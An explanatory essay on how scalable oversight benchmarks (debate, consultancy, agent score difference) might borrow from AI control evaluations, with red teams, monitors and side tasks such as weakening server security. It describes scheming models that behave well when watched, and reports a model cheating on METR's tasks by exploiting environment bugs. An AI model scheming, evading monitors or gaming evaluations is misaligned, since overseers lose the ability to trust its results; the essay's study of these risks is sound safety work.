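# What scalable oversight benchmarks can borrow from AI control evaluations

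## How oversight benchmarks and control evaluations work

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. For example, a person may have to approve or reject a model's program for a hard contest problem that she could not have solved herself. She can test the program on the two or three examples in the problem statement, but wrong programs often pass those tests. Developers train models on judgments like hers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training method, people grade a model's outputs, and training makes the model produce more outputs like the ones graded highly. A grader who keeps approving broken programs therefore trains the model to write more of them.

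An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure by which a weaker judge evaluates a stronger system's output. For example, a second model might look for faults in the output before the judge decides. Researchers compare protocols on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers, usually by measuring how often the judge is right.

AI control is a younger field concerned with a different risk, that a capable model might deliberately work against its developers. A control evaluation tests safety measures on the assumption that the AI system is trying to defeat them. The research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a page, *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, that lists scalable oversight and control as the two areas where AISI wants better benchmarks. But the two kinds of test developed separately, and people who build oversight benchmarks have adopted few of control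 researchers' standard practices. Whether they should adopt more is an open question.

### Judges, protocols and ground truth

The judge in an oversight benchmark is the weaker human or model that gives the verdict or score. Ground truth is the correct answer, which the experimenter knows and withholds from the judge. The need for a known answer makes these experiments difficult to design, because scalable oversight is supposed to work where nobody can check the answer.

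Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this in 2021, which researchers call sandwiching. They test the protocol with a supervisor weaker than the model, then check the result against a better-informed source. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed the idea in full in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using medical advice as an example. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, but also a lot of outdated and wrong material. A group of people with no medical training tries to get reliable advice from it, without help from clinicians or the medical literature. Clinicians judge how well the group did only at the end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps the same roles and judges a protocol by how far it closes the gap between what non-experts achieve with the model and what experts would achieve.

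Few experiments run the full design. Even Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with the answer keys of two existing multiple-choice tests, and let participants question the model but not retrain it. On each test, they also excluded the results of one participant in five, who had scored higher alone than the model did, because sandwiching requires a supervisor less capable than the model. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human supervisors as well, using weaker language models as judges, which made it practical to repeat the experiment over nine tasks and about five million model calls. Most recent work on protocols likewise uses a strong model, a weak model as judge, and an answer key.

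The two dominant protocols are debate and consultancy. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two systems argue before a judge, and the hope is that each will expose the other's errors. In consultancy, one system argues unopposed for an answer. Kenton and colleagues ran the consultant twice on every question, once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, so half of the arguments the judge heard were for a wrong answer. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which graders cannot tell right answers from wrong. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. This is much easier for the judge, because strong models are mostly right on these tasks and a judge who always believed the consultant would do well. The consultant's preferred answers were correct for 88% of questions that came with a source text, 84% of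 those without one, and 71% of those with images.

### One item from question to score

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, print complete transcripts for a few of their test items. One is a contest problem called "Construct a tree". The input is two whole numbers, $n$ and $s$. The program must build a rooted tree of $n$ points whose subtree sizes add up to $s$ (a point's subtree is the point itself plus everything below it). It should also keep the largest number of branches at any point as small as possible. If no tree fits, it should print "No".

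Qwen3.5-122B, a large open-weight model, wrote the program. The judge was a smaller model of the same family, Qwen3.5-35B. Working alone, the larger model solves 73.7% of the problems in this benchmark and the smaller one 65.2%, a moderate gap.

The program first checks for impossible inputs, printing "No" if $s$ is less than $n$ or greater than $n(n+1)/2$. The upper limit is correct because a single long chain gives exactly that total, but the lower limit should be $2n-1$. The total is smallest when every other point is directly under the root, which gives the root a subtree of size $n$ and each of the remaining $n-1$ points a subtree of size 1. With three points, the smallest possible total is therefore 5, but the program wrongly accepts 3 and 4. It passes only four of the experimenters' ten hidden tests, so the ground truth for this item is "incorrect".

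Elasky and colleagues put this same program before the judge under several protocols. In the barest one the judge sees only the problem and the program. It went through the three examples from the problem statement and one trivial case with two points, found that everything matched, and ruled the program correct. That is a false acceptance, the approval of bad work. (The reverse error, refusing good work, is a false rejection.)

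Under debate, the judge also hears from a critic. In this design, the critic may agree with the program's author. It first declares whether it does, and then both sides make two speeches. This time the judge built its own test, with $n = 3$ and $s = 3$, and traced the program step by step. The program answers "Yes" and produces a tree whose total is 5. The judge ruled the program incorrect with a stated confidence of 0.95, and the hidden tests confirm that ruling.

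In the transcript, the critic *agreed* with the wrong program in its opening statement and in both speeches, and the judge marked the critic wrong for doing so. The paper's commentary instead presents this as a case of a critic giving the judge a checkable objection. The critic's first speech does include a long stretch of what look like working notes, in which it works out the $2n-1$ limit and then decides to keep defending its declared position. The author's next speech answers "boundary condition concerns", so the author seems to have seen the notes. The judge may have picked up the limit from them too, or may have checked more carefully on this run. One reversed verdict cannot settle which, so the paper's evidence for debate has to come from the totals.

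The totals work as follows. Every verdict falls into one of four boxes: correct programs that the judge approved or refused, and incorrect programs that it approved or refused. Plain accuracy would flatter a lazy judge, because a judge who approved everything from this author would be right 73.7% of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1. For each of the two labels, "correct" and "incorrect", they take precision $P$ (of the programs to which the judge gave the label, the share that deserved it) and recall $R$ (of the programs that deserved the label, the share to which the judge gave it), and combine them:

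$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two labels. A judge that approves everything scores about 0.85 on the "correct" label and 0 on the other, for a macro-F1 of about 0.42. Over 976 problems, the actual judge scored 0.692 with open consultancy and 0.833 with debate. Part of debate's lead depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the judge scored 0.774 with consultancy and 0.847 with debate, a smaller but still clear difference.

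Other experimenters report plain judge accuracy, as Kenton and colleagues do, or the agent score difference (ASD). *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) defines ASD as the score an agent earns by arguing for the true answer minus the score it earns by arguing for the false one.

### How a control evaluation works

The model that wrote the tree program had been told it was taking part in a collaborative review. It made a mistake and defended it, without any hidden aim. Control researchers assume instead that the model misbehaves on purpose. To make that a serious test of the safeguards, they divide the work between a red team, which supplies the misbehaving model, and a blue team, which designs the safeguards.

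Both teams work in a simulated workplace, called a setting, with two kinds of task. The main task is legitimate work, and how well the model does it measures usefulness. The side task is something forbidden that the model could attempt while doing the main task, and how rarely it succeeds measures safety. AISI's *Introducing ControlArena* gives the example of a coding assistant whose main task is to update the configuration of a company's cloud servers and whose side task is to weaken their security. The red team instructs a strong model to attempt the side task. The blue team might respond with a monitor, a second model that gives each change a suspicion score. Changes with a low score go through. If the score is too high, the system instead uses the work of a weaker model that the developers trust but that writes worse code.

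The blue team chooses how suspicious an output must look before it goes to the weaker model. If the team sends everything slightly odd, few side tasks will succeed, but the code will be mediocre. If it tolerates more suspicion, the code improves and the risk goes up. A control evaluation therefore measures both how often side tasks succeed and how good the code is, and the blue team has to trade safety against code quality.

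According to *Why it's hard to make settings for high-stakes control research*, a setting is usable only if experimenters can check whether the model completed the main task and whether it caused a safety failure, which must be defined precisely enough to check. The paper attributes much of the difficulty of this research to building tasks that meet both requirements. In backdoored-code settings, the model solves programming problems, and the failure is a solution that works but hides a deliberate flaw. Agentic command-line settings give the model a terminal and a job of many steps, and the failure is a forbidden action it could take along the way. ControlArena, which AISI launched on October 22, 2025, is a library of ready-made settings and common safeguards, so researchers don't have to build each experiment from scratch.

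This design is harder to apply to oversight protocols, because people want to use them for training, and training may change the red team's model so that it no longer behaves as the red team intended. The essay *Protocol evaluations* describes a workaround. The developers train the real model as the protocol prescribes and record how well it does on the training data. The red team then has to produce a hostile model that does equally well on the same data. If that model could cause serious harm under the remaining safeguards, good training results do not rule out such harm.

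### The two designs side by side

| | Oversight benchmark | Control evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What is under test | Whether a protocol helps a weaker judge reach the right verdict on a stronger model's work | Whether safeguards hold against a model that is trying to get past them |
| Who plays the bad actor | Often nobody; in assigned-side debate and consultancy, a model with orders to defend a wrong answer | A model that the red team supplies and instructs |
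| What stays fixed | The questions, the models and, in careful studies, the answers under judgement and the length of speeches | The setting, its main and side tasks, and the resources open to each team, such as hours of human review |
| What researchers report | Usually one figure per protocol: judge accuracy, macro-F1 or ASD | Two figures: usefulness on the main task and safety on the side task |

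The second row of the table is a simplification. Oversight benchmarks do contain dishonest arguments, and Kenton and colleagues included them deliberately. But the experimenter chooses which questions the consultant will argue falsely, and the consultant then only has to sound convincing. In a control evaluation, the red team's model can wait for the case where it is least likely to be caught.

*Protocol evaluations* puts the difference between the designs into a formula. Let $U$ stand for what the developers care about, some mixture of usefulness and safety, and call a model "scheming" if it behaves well under observation in order to get its way later. Then

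$$E[U] = E[U \mid \text{scheming}]\,P(\text{scheming}) + E[U \mid \text{no scheming}]\,P(\text{no scheming})$$

where $E$ is an expected value and $P$ a probability. Sandwiching estimates the expected value without scheming. A scheming model that recognised the experiment could behave perfectly throughout, and the result would carry no information about what it does elsewhere. Control evaluations estimate the expected value with scheming. Neither says how likely scheming is. On this accounting the two kinds of test measure different quantities, and an oversight benchmark that took on a hostile model would start to measure a different thing from before, whatever name it kept.

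Oversight benchmarks could borrow three features from control evaluations. An adversarial model is a system that one side of the experiment instructs or trains to get bad work past the overseer. Fixed budgets are limits that the experimenters set in advance on the compute, judge effort, human time or attempts each side may use. A tradeoff curve shows how safe and how useful a protocol is at each level of strictness the experimenters try.

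## The case for testing oversight with models as they behave

One view is that oversight benchmarks need no adversary. Developers train models on judges' verdicts about whatever the models happen to produce, so a benchmark should test judges on that same output, mistakes included, and measure how much a protocol improves their verdicts.

Elasky and colleagues regard false acceptance as the worse of a judge's two errors, because it rewards a flaw, whereas rejecting a good program only withholds a reward. A developer choosing between two protocols therefore wants to know how many of the model's wrong answers the judge will accept. An experiment on the model's own output measures this directly. To use results from a model instructed to deceive, the developer would have to guess how often the real model deceives and how closely the instructed deception resembles its own.

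Experimenters also don't have to create mistakes for a weaker judge to catch. The stronger models in Elasky and colleagues' experiments failed between 26% and 40% of their tasks when working alone.

### What help from a stronger model adds

Bowman and colleagues set up the first sandwiching experiment in 2022. The stronger system was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant trained to be helpful, and nobody told it to mislead anyone. One task used MMLU, a set of exam questions ranging from school to professional subjects. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the story, and could ask the assistant whatever they liked.

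Working alone, the participants answered 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the story questions correctly. The assistant's best scores without them were 66% and 67%. Together they reached 75% and 77%, so the participants were doing more than copying answers. On the story questions, they asked the assistant for quotations and then searched the text for them. On the exam questions, they asked about each option separately, clearing the chat in between, to see whether the assistant's answers contradicted each other. Pooling the participants' answers, weighted by confidence, raised the scores to 78% and 86%, below the published estimates for experts (90% and 93.5%).

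The help also raised people's average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%, and some of that confidence was misplaced. Of the pooled exam answers given with the maximum confidence of 99%, only 81% were right. Participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims because they knew too little to check them. An assistant that hasn't been told to deceive can evidently mislead people quite well, which favours testing with ordinary models. But the experiment was small, with four people per task and a hundred questions in each condition. The experimenters also revealed the right answer after every question, and a real supervisor would not get that feedback.

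Plain chat was the only protocol in that experiment. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, and both with direct answering, in which the judge gets no help. They drew 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models judged, ranging from Gemma 7B, the weakest, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. When the experimenters assigned each side its answer, debate beat consultancy across all the tasks.

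Debate did much less well when compared with direct answering. On some tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see. Debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B on these tasks, but judges did even better when they read the article themselves. On text tasks where judges and debaters had the same information, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant gain. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. Debate made no significant difference on questions with images. Elasky and colleagues interpret these earlier results to mean that some of debate's gains came from giving the judge missing evidence rather than from better checking.

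### When a critic helps

That leaves open whether debate helps a judge who can already see everything relevant, as someone reviewing code usually can. Elasky and colleagues tested this with five pairs of models. Three pairs worked on contest programs from CodeContests+, and two worked on the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and produce the exact output grid. As with the tree program, no debater had to defend an answer it had not chosen.

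The table gives the change from open consultancy to debate, with macro-F1 in points out of 100.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (95% interval) | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking | Wrong answers approved, as a share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% → 98% | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% → 91% | 18.3% → 8.3% |
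| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% → 100% | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% → 31% | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% → 53% | 13.3% → 14.9% |

The paper's headline result is a gain of 7 to 16 points on three pairings and no gain on the other two. The 7-point gain is for the larger Qwen pairing with the simpler judge prompt.

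Most of the improvement came from fewer false acceptances, which fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in the three successful pairings, while false rejections barely changed. The paper calls this a drop in the false positive rate, but the figures are shares of all verdicts. The drop is larger as a share of the wrong programs alone. The Qwen3.5-35B judge approved about six in ten of them after consultancy and about a third after debate, which is still a lot of bad code to reward.

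Whether debate reduces false acceptances also depends on the baseline. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the proposed answer, without any speeches, wrong approvals made up 16.0% of its verdicts, slightly less than after debate. Its main error was rejecting correct answers, which made up another 21.0% of verdicts and fell to 0.8% with debate. For this judge, debate therefore reduced false acceptances only relative to consultancy, which had led it to approve more wrong answers.

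Elasky and colleagues say that debate works when the critic offers a "usable advantage". The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic beat the judge by less than a point or not at all, and the judges did far less checking of their own once a critic had spoken.

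One gpt-oss transcript illustrates the second part. The problem takes a whole number $n$. For $n = 0$, the correct output is 1, but the program prints 4. The critic pointed to this case but misstated what the program would print. The judge responded with a table of checks in which the program prints 1 because of a special rule for $n = 0$, but the program contains no such rule. The judge approved the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

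The condition is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it, and the paper presents it as a hypothesis. Both parts of the condition failed in the same two pairings, so we cannot tell whether either would be enough on its own. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, so general ability might explain the split equally well. The checking rates come from a single reviewer, Claude Opus. No human spot-checked its labels, and in one of the five pairings it was grading its own model family. The two null results also do not rule out a small benefit, of up to about 3 points in one pairing and 5 in the other.

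A further run does fit the hypothesis. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller Qwen model as judge, the debate score barely changed but the consultancy score rose by 11.3 points, so debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. A judge that can find faults itself gains less from a critic. Nearly all of the benefit also came from the critic's opening statement, so a protocol without rebuttals would do almost as well with less compute.

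### Whether model judges can stand in for people

Every judge in these debate experiments was a language model. If the supervisors will be people, it matters whether they respond to a protocol the way the models did.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, showed the same kind of debate to humans and to weaker AI models. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. One pair concerns whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s held back an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for an assigned statement in three short turns. A judge picked a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. The human part of the study had 507 participants across five conditions,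 and about half of them started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not improve accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after), but it made people more confident. The contrast is uncertain, partly because the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The groups also finished only about nine points apart, which could be chance, since the percentages imply groups of only around 90 and 80 people.

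Eight language models judged the same material, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, just short of statistical significance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The other commercial models showed no significant change.

Carro and colleagues favour the explanation that these models mostly knew the answers already. The models started at 85% accuracy or more, so they had little to learn from a debate, whereas people started at 41% and had much more to learn. To reduce this difference, the researchers instructed the models to start with a correct or mistaken belief, which lowered the commercial models' starting accuracy to around 50%. GPT-4o then gained 7 points from debate and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, both significant, so the flat "do not" in the paper's title is too strong. But the researchers acknowledge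 that a model acting out a belief is an odd substitute for a person who holds one. They also list two other limitations: the gap in ability between debaters and commercial judges was narrow, and the tasks needed little reasoning.

The safer conclusion is that a result with model judges can't be assumed to apply to people without a separate test. Concluding that model judges are worse would go too far.

 

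Developers who already train models on other models' verdicts need to know how well those judges perform. A benchmark with model judges measures this directly, because here the model judge is not a stand-in for another kind of judge. The case for testing models as they behave applies to judges too, so the benchmark should use the same judge that developers will use in practice. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging debates is unfamiliar to current models, because their training favours answering questions directly, and that some training in the task would help.

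### A good score from a cooperative model

In the successful pairings of Elasky and colleagues, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. The judges did check, but in effect they took on the critic's accuracy, which is good as long as the critic is trying to be accurate. If the critic endorsed wrong programs on purpose, the judge might catch many of them or almost none, and the totals don't show which. The main objection to testing with models as they behave is that a high score may reflect either a sound protocol or simply a cooperative model.

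Results from other kinds of evaluation can also depend heavily on how a model behaves. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In this test, described in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempts more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes people, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

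GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which for METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model that the group had tested with the same basic set-up. The estimate then depended on what to do with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
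| Discard | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. The evaluators say that they understood this as a check for confidential material and that it did not change their conclusions.)

A time horizon measures ability, so the case applies to oversight benchmarks only by analogy. Both kinds of measurement depend on a trustworthy answer key. If a model can get at the hidden tests, a bad program may pass them, and the experimenter will record the judge's approval as correct. The contest problems in CodeContests+ are fairly safe from this because the model submits one program and has no test environment to tamper with. Long tasks in which a model runs commands and edits files are more exposed, and they make up a growing share of the work that needs supervision.

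The same episode also gives some support to ordinary testing. Nobody instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to cheat, and an ordinary evaluation detected it doing so. Because models sometimes misbehave without being told to, a benchmark built on their actual behavior will include some misconduct.

But it will include only the misconduct that evaluators detect, and an undetected cheat counts as a success. METR also notes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can change how often a model cheats, so "as they behave" describes a model in one set-up. The evaluators would not be reassured if a future model showed far less bad behaviour, since it might have learned to avoid detection. This is the hardest part of the objection for an oversight benchmark to answer, because more ordinary data would not show whether the model was behaving better or hiding its misconduct better.

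### What orders to lie do to the comparison

An obvious remedy is to order the model to argue for wrong answers, as assigned-side consultancy does. Bowman and colleagues saw this as an advantage of debate in sandwiching experiments, because it makes even a well-meaning model argue as well as it can for a wrong answer, which gives the human participants a harder and more realistic test.

But telling consultants which answer to argue for can bias the comparison. A judge who always believes the consultant does well when consultants choose their own answers, but scores exactly 50% when the experimenter assigns right and wrong answers equally often. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy with assigned answers is probably a weak baseline, so beating it proves little. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues let consultants choose their answers.

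Whether models argue for assigned answers or for ones they would choose themselves affects which protocol ranks higher. When answers were assigned, debate beat consultancy across all nine tasks. Kenton and colleagues then looked only at the transcripts in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, had argued for the answer it would have chosen anyway. In these transcripts, consultancy led to more accurate verdicts on tasks with a hidden article. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either protocol, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

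Debate kept an important advantage in catching wrong answers. In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they were much better at spotting a wrong choice, but lost some accuracy when the choice was right. A developer who mainly fears rewarding bad work might accept that tradeoff, even with no gain in overall accuracy.

A lie assigned by an experimenter can also be easier to catch than a model's honest mistake, and probably easier than a lie from a model that chooses when to lie. Judges in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues were worse at rejecting a wrong answer that the consultant had chosen than one the experimenters had assigned. The researchers suggest a difference in difficulty as the reason, since wrong answers assigned at random fall on easy and hard questions alike, while a model's own mistakes cluster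 on the hard ones. They add that their models had been trained to be honest, which may make them poor liars on command.

This is a good reason to keep naturally occurring errors in any oversight benchmark, but it does not show that a benchmark needs nothing else. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues trained a model on the verdicts they measured, although both groups hope that protocols like these will supply training rewards. A model rewarded for convincing a particular judge may learn to argue differently, and a score taken before training would not reflect that change.

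## The case for measuring the incentive to be honest

Developers who train a model on a judge's verdicts need to know what behavior those verdicts will reward. Judge accuracy is an indirect guide, because it depends partly on how honest the model was during the test. In a 2025 workshop paper, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring the incentive to be honest directly. They would evaluate a protocol by how much better an agent (the model that argues before the judge) scores for arguing the truth than for arguing a falsehood.

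This matters only if models adjust what they argue to what the judge will reward. Some evidence suggests that they do, even without further training. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), researchers described to each model a judge whose views conflicted with its own, then let it choose which side of a question to defend. The models tended to pick the judge's side.

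### Two runs of the same question

To compute the agent score difference (ASD), experimenters take a question with one true and one false answer and run the protocol twice. In the first run the agent argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up believing that answer with probability $p_{\text{true}}$. In the second run the agent argues for the false answer, and the judge ends up believing *that* answer with probability $p_{\text{false}}$. The agent's score in each run is the logarithm of the judge's belief in the answer it argued for. Full belief earns 0, and the score becomes more negative as belief falls. Subtracting one score from the other gives

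$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{true}}}{p_{\text{false}}}$$

If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, then with natural logarithms the agent scores −0.22 for the truth and −0.51 for the falsehood, so the ASD is about 0.29. An ASD of zero would mean that the agent scores as well by lying as by being honest, and a negative ASD would mean that it scores better by lying.

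The probabilities can add up to 1.4 because they come from separate runs, in which the judge heard different arguments. In the second run the judge gives the false answer 0.6 and therefore the true answer 0.4, down from 0.8 in the first. The two numbers have to sum to one only if the judge ignores the agent. A judge who gave the true answer 0.8 whatever the agent argued would give the false one 0.2, for an ASD of $\log 4$, or about 1.39. In the example, listening to the agent lowers the judge's ASD to $\log(0.8/0.6)$, or about 0.29.

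The same example shows how ASD can differ from accuracy. The judge picks the right answer in the first run and the wrong one in the second. Its accuracy over the pair is therefore 50%, no better than chance, even though the agent scores higher by telling the truth.

### A judge who believes everything

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate the problem with accuracy using an imaginary protocol, OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the agent says. The judge is then exactly as accurate as the agent, so if the agent is right 88% of the time, OpenTrust scores 88%, which would be hard for many real protocols to match. But the judge believes the agent completely in both runs, so the ASD is $\log 1 - \log 1 = 0$. If a developer trained a model on OpenTrust's verdicts, every answer would earn the same reward, and the model would have no incentive to be truthful. Real judges came close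 to this in the open consultancy runs of Kenton and colleagues.

Debate researchers could already expose a gullible judge by making the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, traces this baseline to an experiment for which researchers hired half of New York University's debate team. The judges, who had not read the story under discussion, did significantly better after a debate than after hearing a single consultant, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

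Random assignment stops a gullible judge from looking good, but it creates a weak-baseline problem. Let $a$ be the judge's accuracy when the agent argues for the truth, $b$ its accuracy when the agent argues for a falsehood, and $\lambda$ the share of questions on which the agent argues for the truth. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \lambda a + (1-\lambda)\, b$$

For OpenTrust, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so accuracy equals $\lambda$, which the judge can't influence. Debate depends much less on $\lambda$, because both answers always have an advocate. The experimenter's choice of $\lambda$ therefore largely determines how far debate beats consultancy. When $\lambda$ is one half, a protocol can beat consultancy comfortably and still be worse than leaving the judge alone. When the consultant chooses which answer to argue, as in Elasky and colleagues' work, the trusting judge again gets credit for accuracy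 it did nothing to produce. A developer can't learn from either value of $\lambda$ what the model would argue after being trained under the protocol.

ASD avoids the choice by keeping the two runs apart. It also gives the unaided judge a score on the same scale, so experimenters can compare every protocol with using no protocol.

But ASD is less of a departure than OpenTrust suggests. If the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, the natural equivalent of ASD is the rate at which it accepts true answers minus the rate at which it accepts false ones, or $a - (1-b)$. Statisticians call this Youden's J and use it to assess diagnostic tests. It equals twice the average of $a$ and $b$, minus one, so it ranks protocols exactly as accuracy does when $\lambda$ is one half. Compared with a coin-flip experiment that includes an unaided judge, ASD mainly adds the judge's degree of confidence.

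Experimenters can also compute J from a model's ordinary mistakes. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge*, did so after a commenter pointed out that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are evenly split, even if the verdicts are random. Debate still beat consultancy significantly in five of their eight comparisons, which by then included three on maths problems. For the larger Qwen pair on contest programs, their figures imply that J rose by about 0.29.

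But a J computed this way compares different questions. Since a model tends to make its own mistakes on hard questions, J mixes the effect of honesty with the effect of difficulty. In ASD the agent argues both sides of the *same* question, which is closer to training, where a model chooses among several possible responses to one question.

### Debate on grade-school maths

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also wrote SOlib, a Python library for running such comparisons. To add a protocol, a researcher writes a procedure that takes an agent, a question and an answer to argue for, and returns the judge's probability.

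They tried it on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible false answer to each question. It was told to make errors of method, since an agent with a calculator would be unlikely to get the arithmetic wrong, and to remove any wording that might give the false answer away. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku argued both with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 argued only without one. GPT-4o mini was the judge throughout.

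The experiment replaced the logarithm with the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of a probability. If the judge believes the agent's answer with probability $p$, the agent's score is

$$S(p) = -\left[(1-p)^2 + (1-p)^2\right] = -2(1-p)^2$$

with one squared error for each of the two answers. (Brier scores often count only one of the errors, but the published ASDs exceed 1, which is possible only with both.) Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 now give −0.08 and −0.32, for an ASD of 0.24. The highest possible value is 2 and the lowest −2, whereas the logarithmic version has no limits, so one extreme question can dominate its average.

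| Protocol | Brier-based ASD | Expected judge score (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four variants | 1.37 to 1.42 | −0.16 to −0.14 |
| Unaided judge | 1.24 | −0.24 |
| One-sided argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 | −0.34 |
| Consultancy, four variants | 0.28 to 0.37 | −0.63 to −0.55 |

The last column measures how good the judge's own probabilities were, weighted by how likely the agent is to argue each side. It is useful for the third row, where one-sided argument left the incentive for honesty the same as with no argument but made the judge's verdicts worse. A developer who looked only at ASD would think the two protocols equivalent.

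Debate's lead over the unaided judge is small. When the two probabilities sum to one, the Brier-based ASD simplifies to $4p_{\text{true}} - 2$, so the unaided judge must have given the true answer an average probability of 0.81. Under debate, where both answers always have a defender, roughly the same conversion gives 0.84 to 0.86. By a rough calculation from the published scores, the standard error on the unaided judge's ASD is a little over 0.1, and debate's lead is only 0.13 to 0.19. Using the same questions for every protocol cancels some of that noise. All four variants of debate scored higher than the unaided judge, but they shared questions, agents and a judge, so their results are not independent.

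Consultancy's deficit is far too large to be noise. A judge giving yes-or-no verdicts would produce the same scores by accepting true answers only 14 to 18 percentage points more often than false ones. The cause is less clear. Unlike in one-sided argument, the judge's side could ask the consultant questions, but it would be surprising if that did so much harm. The consultant also had different instructions from the agent in the one-sided protocol, and the prompt for writing the questions described the consultant as "informed" while warning that it might not be honest. The experiment can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the prompts.

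Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also report that debate, unlike consultancy, makes truthfulness more attractive as judges become more capable. Their experiment doesn't support this, because it varied the arguing model and used only one model as judge. The claim would be shaky even if it were about more capable arguing models, because the fitted slopes for the four variants of consultancy range from −7.2 to +6.8, and one-sided argument has the steepest upward slope (+12.1).

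So the experiment is better evidence for the measure than for debate. It shows that ASD is practical to compute and can reveal when a protocol rewards lying nearly as much as honesty. Testing whether debate improves on an unaided judge will take more questions, more judges and harder problems, as the researchers say. All the models date from 2024, and the judge could already do most of the maths.

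### What an assigned falsehood leaves out

The run in which the agent argues for a false answer adds a mild adversary to the benchmark. As in assigned-side consultancy, the agent can't choose when to lie. It also can't pick the wrong answer it could best defend, and nobody has trained it to succeed. A model with these advantages would probably be believed more often when lying, so its true ASD would be lower than the measured one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that the misbehaviour in such tests is simulated.

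Evidence on how well models argue for assigned positions is mixed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* suggests that assigned falsehoods are easier to resist than sincere errors. The same researchers also found that arguments *against* a model's beliefs were rated higher in quality in side-by-side comparisons. Persuasiveness matters more for ASD, because the agent's score depends on what the judge believes, not on the argument's quality.

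Training would also favour the arguments that worked best, which may be quite unlike typical ones. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitates this process with little compute by sampling many solutions to each problem from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and keeping the ones that a weaker judge rated highest. On ten coding questions, stronger selection raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of solutions that were correct. Adding a critic removed the effect. Ten questions are weak evidence, but the mechanism is easy to understand. If one false solution in twenty is unusually convincing, selection will find it, while an ASD based on one argument per side will usually miss it.

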